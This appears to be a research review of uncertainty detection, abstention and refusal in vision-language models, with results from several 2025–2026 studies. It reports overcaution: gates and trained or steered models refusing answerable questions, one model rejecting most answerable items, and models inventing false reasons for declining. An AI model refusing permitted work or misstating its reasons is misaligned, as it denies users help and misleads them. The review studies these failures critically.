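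A 50% probability that a light bulb is on could mean that the evidence is balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability, distinguishes these cases by letting an observer leave some belief unassigned. Suppose one observer assigns 0.6 to "on" and 0.2 to "off" and leaves 0.2 unassigned, while another assigns 0.1 to "on" and 0.8 to "off" and leaves 0.1 unassigned. The unassigned belief measures each observer's ignorance. To measure their conflict, we multiply the beliefs they assign to opposite states and add the products, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

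In a language model, the final layer scores each candidate word by adding up contributions from many internal features. Huang and colleagues treat positive contributions as evidence for a word and negative ones as evidence against it. For candidate j, let e_j⁻ be the total evidence against it, and let η_j⁺ and η_j⁻ be normalised measures of support and opposition. Then

$$\text{Conflict} = \sum_j \eta_j^+\,\eta_j^- \qquad \text{Ignorance} = \sum_j \exp(-e_j^-)$$

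Conflict is high when a word has strong evidence both for and against it. Ignorance is high when there is little evidence against any candidate word. A word with no evidence against it adds 1 to the ignorance total, while a word with opposing evidence of 3 adds 0.05. Each score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens, and a system can abstain when either score exceeds a chosen threshold.

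Huang and colleagues tested both scores on four open models and four kinds of misbehaviour:

- **Hallucinations:** wrong answers about objects and relations in photographs.
- **Jailbreaks:** images or prompts designed to obtain harmful content, or misleading labels written on an image.
- **Adversarial errors:** errors caused by tiny, deliberate changes to an image.
- **Out-of-distribution (OOD) failures:** wrong answers about photographs with heavy damage or in the style of a painting.

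The table gives the average AUROC for separating correct from incorrect responses. Self-consistency and semantic entropy each used ten sampled answers. The next column gives the best result from three other methods, two based on text probability and one on internal signs of refusal.

| Misbehaviour | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy | Best other baseline | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
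| Hallucinations | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.742 | 0.761 | 0.657 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.646 | 0.668 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.665 |
| Adversarial errors | 0.650 | 0.636 | 0.717 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| OOD failures | 0.585 | 0.561 | 0.694 | 0.894 | 0.948 |

Both new scores can be computed from a single answer. Conflict took about a thousandth of a second to compute, compared with 0.9 seconds for the sampling methods. However, both new scores require access to the model's internal activations, which companies rarely provide for closed models.

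Huang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come with high conflict and OOD failures with high ignorance. The link between hallucinations and conflict held in three of the four models, but in InternVL2.5 ignorance detected hallucinations better than conflict did (0.768 against 0.611). Ignorance detected OOD failures better in all four models, but by a large margin only in DeepSeek-VL2.

The very high scores in the last two rows need a further check. Every adversarial question asks whether the image shows its true label, so the right answer is always "yes". An uncertainty score that was simply higher for "no" than for "yes" would separate wrong answers from right ones without measuring uncertainty. The OOD questions were also yes-or-no, and Qwen2.5-VL answered only 27% of them correctly, well below chance, so its errors were systematic. Comparing right and wrong answers that use the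 same word would show how much of the result comes from the difference between "yes" and "no".

The models in this study rarely abstained, even when told to choose "None of the above" if unsure. On the hallucination questions, Qwen2.5-VL chose it less than 5% of the time and InternVL2.5 about 0.5%. "None of the above" may be a less natural way to abstain than "unknown" here, since every question had a valid answer among the choices.

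### Comparing an image with stored examples

Hariharan, Xu and Yan (2026), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference*, use evidence from outside the language model. Their system finds the five most similar pictures in a database of about 130,000 labelled images. It gives each picture a weight that increases with its similarity s to the new image:

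$$w_j = \frac{\exp(20\,s_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{5}\exp(20\,s_m)}$$

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a large bird, and the system retrieves these pictures:

| Label | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 0.90 | 0.337 |
| Goose | 0.88 | 0.226 |
| Crane | 0.87 | 0.185 |
| Goose | 0.86 | 0.151 |
| Crane | 0.84 | 0.101 |

The weights add up to 0.71 for "goose" and 0.29 for "crane", a margin of 0.43. The entropy of these two shares is 0.60. The highest similarity (0.90) and the average (0.87) exceed their minimums of 0.8416 and 0.8285. The reliability score combines the support for the top label with the average similarity, which counts as 1 if it reaches its minimum:

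$$R = 0.6 \times 0.71 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.83$$

The system gives a plain answer only if R is at least 0.85, the margin is at least 0.50, the entropy is at most 0.30 and the minimum similarities are met. This photograph does not meet all of these conditions, but it does meet those for a cautious answer (R of at least 0.70 and a margin of at least 0.25), so the system would answer that the bird may be a goose. If the fourth picture had been a crane, the margin would have fallen to 0.12 and the system would have abstained.

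On 5,000 test images, the gate reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 14.16% to 11.12% by rejecting 10.96% of the images. It removed 213 of the 708 wrong answers, along with 335 correct ones. Most of its rejections were therefore over-refusals, although it did pick out harder images, since 61% of the rejected answers were correct, compared with 89% of the accepted ones.

The gate in the experiment probably checked only the two minimum similarities, which Hariharan and colleagues set to exclude roughly the lowest 10%. It does not seem to have used the full rule from the example, because under that rule every rejected image would have R below 0.775, and the published average for rejected images is 0.81.

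These figures also measure errors by an image-retrieval system, not by a language model. The language model LLaVA only wrote the description that accompanied the result. In one example, LLaVA could describe an airliner correctly, but the database had no airliners. The closest matches included cranes and sharks, so the system declined to name a category. That protects against a wrong label, but a user asking what the picture showed would have received a less definite answer than LLaVA could give.

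This method also fails when errors are consistent. If the encoder places an unfamiliar object close to five pictures of the same wrong category, similarity and agreement will both be high. Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their results, 226 of the roughly 495 wrong answers that passed the gate had a reliability score of at least 0.85.

### Uncertainty that does not reach the answer

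A model may also register that evidence is missing and still answer. In August 2026, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, in *TRAPSBench*, tested this with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics tasks. Each pair has an answerable version and an unanswerable one that differs in a single respect:

- **Occlusion:** a wall hides the outcome, such as a collision.
- **Chaotic motion:** the video stops before the outcome is clear, for instance while dice are still tumbling.
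- **Ill-posed question:** the video is unchanged, but the question has no answer, for example because it mentions a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

A simulator provides the correct answers, and three LLM judges decide whether a response answers or abstains. The main score is

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstention rate} - \text{false abstention rate})$$

A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. The table compares a standard prompt with one that tells the model to write "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. The score is an average over four sets of tasks, so it differs slightly from a score calculated from the other columns.

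| Model | Accuracy, standard prompt | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% | 0.246 → 0.441 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.126 → 0.447 |
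| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 16 models with the standard prompt. The instruction made most of the larger models much better at abstaining, with few additional false abstentions. Gemma improved, but its over-refusals rose sharply.

In a sample of about 100 wrong responses from each of six models, 87% to 99% reported visual details that were not in the video, so most were not simply forecasts, such as a prediction of how dice will land. The models were about four times as likely to abstain when the question was faulty as when the visual evidence was missing. Reasoning before answering did not consistently help. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct abstentions from 34% to 49%, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained less often than the ordinary one (29% against 38%), even though its reasoning often expressed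 doubt.

Pramono and colleagues looked for uncertainty inside Qwen3-VL-8B by training probes, like those Ben-Levi and colleagues used for mirages, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable versions of tasks. They trained each probe on one set of tasks and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed just by recognising a wall. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. The average barely changed when they used only the unanswerable tasks that the model had answered anyway and their answerable partners. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the test results.

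They also changed the model's activations along the direction that separated the two versions. With the "I don't know" instruction, pushing towards "unanswerable" raised abstentions on answerable videos from 11% to 54%, and pushing the other way lowered abstentions on unanswerable ones from 67% to 32%. This is causal evidence that the direction influences abstention, but both changes made the responses worse. With the standard prompt, the same push towards "unanswerable" raised abstentions on answerable videos only from 0% to 1%. In LLaVA-Video, this push worked with either prompt, so not all models depend so strongly on the prompt.

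Pramono and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is expression, not perception. Their results are evidence that the three open models they examined contain an unused signal, but perception is clearly a problem too. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 72% of the answerable questions correctly, so even perfect abstention would have left its score at about 0.72.

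## Can instructions, training or steering make refusals follow the evidence?

The TRAPSBench experiments showed that instructing a model or steering its activations can make it refuse more often. However, the model may just have become more willing to refuse, whether or not evidence is missing.

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (October 2026) compared three ways of increasing refusals on the same questions: added instructions, further training, and steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. They tested InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 questions about 176 images from MoHoBench, whose questions are all supposed to be unanswerable.

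### Labelling the reason for a refusal

An LLM judge, Qwen3.5, gave each response one of four labels. A user might ask for the colour of the cyclist's jacket in a thermal image, which cannot show colour.

| Label | Sample response |
|---|---|
| Attempted answer | "The jacket is yellow." |
| Evidence-based refusal | "A thermal image does not record colour, so I cannot tell." |
| Safety-based refusal | "Describing a stranger's clothing could put them at risk, so I can't help." |
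| Generic refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that." |

The judge also flagged any response that both refused and tried to answer, such as "A thermal image does not record colour, but the jacket is yellow." Such a response still gets one of the four labels, so it can count as a refusal even though it gives an unsupported colour.

The labels record the reason stated in a model's response, which may not be what caused the refusal. The evidence-based label is also broad, covering false premises, ambiguous references and judgements that no image could settle. Suresh and colleagues do not report comparing the judge's labels with human ones.

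### Three instructions in two positions

Suresh and colleagues wrote three instructions and placed each either before or after the question:

- **Evidence:** refuse, with an explanation, if the image lacks sufficient evidence or the answer is uncertain.
- **Safety:** refuse to give operational details for dangerous requests, but answer harmless ones normally.
- **General:** "If the following request should not be answered, refuse and briefly explain why."

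The questions were harmless, so the safety instruction gave the models no reason to refuse. It checked whether any added text about refusing would have the same effect. The table shows the percentage of questions refused, first with the instruction before the question and then with it after.

| Model | No instruction | Evidence | Safety | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 / 33.3 | 27.1 / 24.2 | 55.3 / 47.0 |
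| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 / 57.3 | 32.9 / 26.8 | 57.4 / 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 / 79.9 | 33.1 / 32.3 | 56.2 / 62.0 |

The evidence and general instructions raised refusals by 18.4 to 45.2 percentage points, while the safety instruction changed them by −2.3 to +13.2, so the effect depended on the instruction's content. However, the safety instruction is not a neutral control, because it tells the model to answer harmless requests. An unrelated sentence of the same length would have been better.

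The safety instruction affected InternVL3-2B most, but only 12 of that model's 900 responses were safety-based refusals. Most of its additional refusals were evidence-based or generic. Mentioning refusal at all seems to have made this model decline more often.

Placing the general instruction before the question raised InternVL3-2B's evidence-based refusals from 8.6% to 37.3%, even though the instruction gives no criterion for refusing. This rise is more informative than the one under the evidence instruction, which gives the model the wording of a good refusal to repeat.

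Some of the added refusals are of doubtful value. When the evidence instruction came after the question, Qwen refused 68% of subjective and philosophical questions, up from 6%. These questions account for nearly half of Qwen's overall increase in refusals, although many of them can be answered with a reasonable opinion.

Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL models but raised them by 14.9 points in Qwen. Moving the general instruction also lowered refusals in InternVL and raised them in Qwen. Developers would therefore need to test both positions on their own model. The bounded prompts for sensor explanations also worked much better on some models than on others.

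### Changes that an average conceals

With the safety instruction before the question, Qwen's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 points. This might suggest that the instruction did almost nothing. Comparing the two responses to each question gives a different picture:

| | Refused with the instruction | Answered with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused without it** | 241 | 71 |
| **Answered without it** | 57 | 531 |

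Qwen switched between answering and refusing on 128 of the questions (14%). It gave 71 new answers and 57 new refusals, a net gain of 14 answers. Nearly 22% of its responses changed label, because the four labels also distinguish between reasons for refusing.

Moving an instruction from one side of the question to the other had similar effects. Depending on the model and instruction, 14% to 24% of questions switched between an answer and a refusal, and 21% to 32% changed label.

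Some of this switching may come from the models' instability rather than from the meaning or position of the text. Suresh and colleagues do not report how often responses change when the same prompt is run twice, but their steering experiment gives a rough idea. A push in a random direction switched about 9% of Qwen's responses between answering and refusing, while hardly changing its refusal rate. The 14% under the safety instruction is higher, but much of it could be the same kind of instability.

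### Training on refusals

Supervised fine-tuning makes good example responses more likely, while preference optimisation makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. The study included three versions of preference optimisation. DPO measures the change against the original model, ORPO combines the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, and SimPO compares the two responses without using the original model.

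Suresh and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 MoHoBench examples and tested it on images outside the training set. They also asked it to describe each of the 176 test images, a request it had no reason to refuse, and measured its accuracy on 650 questions from MMMU, a test of college-level subjects. The table gives results without an added instruction for InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in that order.

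| Training | Unanswerable questions refused | Mixed responses | Descriptions refused | Change in MMMU accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% / 27% / 35% | 2% / 2% / 2% | 0 | |
| Supervised | 88% / 90% / 95% | 28% / 17% / 18% | 0 | 0.0 / +0.9 / −2.2 |
| DPO | 40% / 31% / 89% | 2% / 1% / 24% | 0 | −0.3 / −0.6 / −1.2 |
| ORPO | 84% / 87% / 94% | 33% / 13% / 22% | 0 | +0.5 / +0.8 / −1.1 |
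| SimPO | 20% / 28% / 39% | 3% / 2% / 3% | 0 | −0.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

Supervised training and ORPO had much larger effects than any instruction, but they also produced many mixed responses, which combine a refusal with an attempt to answer. After supervised training, and with the evidence instruction before the question, InternVL3-2B refused 99.7% of the questions, but the judge flagged 277 of its 900 responses as mixed. If mixed responses are not counted as refusals, the refusal rate is about 69%, still far above the untrained model's 41%.

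The same training method can have very different effects on refusals. DPO raised refusals by 54 points in Qwen and by less than 5 in InternVL3-8B. SimPO had little effect here, but Zhu and colleagues, who created MoHoBench, report refusal rates of 78% and 98% for SimPO-trained models. Differences in the training settings may explain the gap.

No trained model refused to describe an image, so training did not make the models refuse indiscriminately. The MMMU results are also reassuring, although the margin of error for Qwen after supervised training includes a loss of almost 5 points. But a general request for a description is easy to tell apart from the specific questions in MoHoBench, so a model that had learned to decline most specific questions could still describe every image. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching questions that could be answered from the images.

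### Steering towards refusal

To steer a model, Suresh and colleagues first recorded its activations on up to 5,000 training questions, at one layer and at the last token before the response. They divided the questions into those the model had refused, R, and those it had answered, A. The steering direction v is the difference between the average activations h of the two groups:

$$v = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} h_i - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i$$

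They matched the groups by question category because models refuse some categories, such as false-premise questions, far more often than others, such as philosophical questions. Without matching, the direction might partly have represented the difference between categories.

During a response, they moved the activations a fixed distance α in that direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

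For example, if activations had only two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) for refused questions and (0, −3) for answered ones, v would be the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. With α = 8, steering would add 8 × (3, 4)/5 = (4.8, 6.4) to the activations. Steering added the same vector at each new token, and the vector's length did not depend on the instruction.

Any large enough disturbance might make a model refuse, so the researchers tested two controls of equal strength. One was a random direction, and the other was a direction recalculated after shuffling the labels "refused" and "answered" within each category. The table gives effects in percentage points, first without an instruction and then with the evidence instruction before the question.

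| Model | Increase in refusals | Advantage over random direction | Advantage over shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 8.0 / 8.3 | 8.1 / 11.9 | 9.6 / 10.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 4.4 / 3.9 | 6.4 / 5.8 | 4.9 / 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.2 / 9.7 | 6.0 / 11.6 | 5.2 / 10.4 |

Steering also raised refusals on prompts that had not been used to find the direction. Refusals rose in all 21 combinations of three models and seven prompt conditions, by 1.1 to 15.1 points, and only one increase was within the margin of error. The steered models did not refuse any of 704 requests for descriptions, and their MMMU accuracy changed by less than half a point.

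Steering was less reliable at producing refusals based on the evidence. Of the responses that switched from answering to refusing, between 43% and 82% became evidence-based refusals, and most of the others became generic ones. Between 2% and 5% of all responses switched from a refusal to an answer. The controls used only one random and one shuffled direction per model, so they are useful comparisons but not a full estimate of what chance could produce.

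These results are causal evidence that the direction influences refusal, but they do not establish that an unmodified model uses it to judge whether an image contains the answer. MoHoBench has no answerable questions, so the images lacked the answer in both groups used to calculate the direction. The groups may differ in how obvious the problem was, or in how readily the model declines a certain style of question. Even the direction that Pramono and colleagues built from matched answerable and unanswerable tasks caused over-refusals.

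Steering can also enforce refusals unrelated to the evidence. *Steering to Say No* (2026) describes a method for making a model decline topics that an operator has ruled out, such as mathematics. The method outperformed fine-tuning on 200 examples in 41 of 48 settings, while instructions alone often had almost no effect. An operator might want such a restriction, but the model may well refuse questions that the images answer.

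### Training with matched answerable questions

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) provides the missing comparison. Its benchmark, VAD-R, has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions about unedited photographs. Most of the unanswerable ones are about something too small or partly hidden. One person checked 100 of the test questions and confirmed 93 of the annotations.

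The researchers also tried to prevent models from succeeding by recognising the style of unanswerable questions. A classifier given only the question and answer options identified the unanswerable items in the earlier benchmark by Miyai and colleagues with 90% accuracy. On VAD-R its accuracy was 48%, about chance. The researchers had used a similar classifier to remove easily recognised questions from VAD-R, so a different one might still find clues.

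When asked to answer the questions, the eight open models declined an average of 11% of the unanswerable ones, and the three closed models declined 16%. When asked instead whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, the open models correctly identified 78% of these questions as unanswerable, and the closed models 95%. He and Chen attribute the gap to models failing to act on information they already have.

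The models also rejected 23% and 32% of the answerable questions, so part of the gap comes from greater caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 98.7% of the unanswerable questions but wrongly rejected 61.6% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 89.4% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly rejected only 9.9% of the answerable ones.

To turn this judgement into action, He and Chen trained small Qwen models with a method called Rep2Act:

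1. A small classifier reads the model's later layers and estimates whether the question is answerable.
2. The model commits to "answerable" or "unanswerable" before writing anything else. The decision combines the classifier's estimate with the model's own probabilities for the two words.
3. The model writes its reasoning and then either answers or explains what is missing.

One part of the training rewards a clear decision. If v_A and v_U are the model's scores for the two options, and s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, the loss is

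$$L = \max\big(0,\ 1 - s\,(v_A - v_U)\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the correct option leads by at least 1. Another part makes the reference response more likely after the correct decision than after the wrong one, to discourage responses that contradict the decision. Responses followed the decision 89% of the time with only the first part and 99.3% of the time with both.

The table compares Rep2Act with ordinary supervised training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on different styles of response.

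| Training responses | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.3% | 0% |
| Short | 28.0% | 2.0% |
| Short, with reasoning | 73.3% | 18.7% |
| Detailed | 63.3% | 8.0% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 65.3% | 12.0% |
| Rep2Act | 86.0% | 13.3% |

Every version that learned to decline also refused some answerable questions, a problem the MoHoBench experiments could not measure. Rep2Act offered the best trade-off, but it still declined about one answerable question in eight. Each column is based on 150 questions, so differences of a few points between versions could be chance. Rep2Act's scores on three general benchmarks, including POPE, changed by less than one point.

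Rep2Act helped much less on unfamiliar material. On VAD-R, it raised the share of correct decisions to answer or decline a question from 56.7% to 86.3%. The share rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench, which includes computer code, geometry and tables, and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA, which uses altered photographs and questions. The results on these two datasets are only slightly above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

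He and Chen emphasise a better result on TUBench, using that benchmark's own prompts. Rep2Act's average F1 for unanswerable questions was 53.3%, against 52.2% for GPT-4o. Beating GPT-4o here is a weak standard, because a model that declined every question would score about 65%. Accuracy, which is more informative, rose from 59.2% to 64.9% with the same prompts. Some of what the model learned transferred, but far less than its results on familiar material suggest.

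A model can decline at the right time but give a false reason. Another method in the comparison detects unanswerable questions and makes the model begin with a fixed apology, then lets it complete the reason. With this method, the 3B model chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its responses were fully correct, partly because it invented reasons for declining. *Abstain-R1* (2026) addresses this problem in a text-only model by also rewarding it for identifying the missing information.

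### Learning to tolerate damaged images

*Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to make models less sensitive to image damage and other changes that don't affect the answer. It shares much of its theory with the work on effective mutual information (EMI), which Changdae Oh also led.

The method, called Vittle, rewards internal representations Z that retain information about the correct response Y but discard other information about the input X:

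$$\max\ I(Z;Y) - \beta\,I(Z;X)$$

The constant β sets how strongly training penalises extra information. These quantities are too hard to calculate directly, so Vittle approximates them. Three quarters of the way through the language model, a small network converts each token's vector into a distribution of possible vectors, described by an average and a spread. During training, the model draws a vector at random from this distribution and blends it with the original. A penalty keeps each distribution close to a standard one, which limits how much detail it can carry.

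The table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B after ordinary training and after one version of Vittle. The POPE scores are accuracies, and the open-question scores are a GPT-4o judge's ratings relative to reference answers.

| Test | Ordinary training | Vittle |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, original images | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| POPE, damaged images | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| Open questions, original | 77.8 | 76.1 |
| Open questions, damaged images | 73.4 | 74.2 |
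| Open questions, altered text | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| Open questions, both changed | 62.3 | 64.4 |

Vittle's gains are small. On POPE, it improved accuracy on the original images almost as much as on the damaged ones, so damage still lowered accuracy by nearly 3 points. On open questions, changing both the image and the text lowered the score by 11.7 points with Vittle and 15.5 without it, but part of that difference comes from Vittle's lower starting score. The loss in EMI under these shifts was almost the same, at 0.025 with Vittle and 0.026 without it. Another model, Prism-7B, gained much more on the open questions, where its score rose from 53.8 to 63.2.

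Vittle increased training time by about 20% and hardly slowed the model's responses. Oh and colleagues did not measure refusals. In one of their examples, the trained model gave identical responses to an original image and a damaged copy. This is desirable if the relevant detail survives the damage, but the same consistency could lead a model to answer when the detail has disappeared. Oh and colleagues also caution that the method may not help with images from a completely different field.

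### Small models and large ones

These researchers trained or steered models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Their results are a poor guide to how larger models would behave, because DPO and the placement of an instruction had very different effects even on models of similar size. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside users of closed models can usually change only the prompt.

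The closest evidence for large models comes from OpenAI's test with missing charts, in which GPT-5.2 lost much of GPT-5's improvement. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests with each new model, using both answerable and unanswerable questions.
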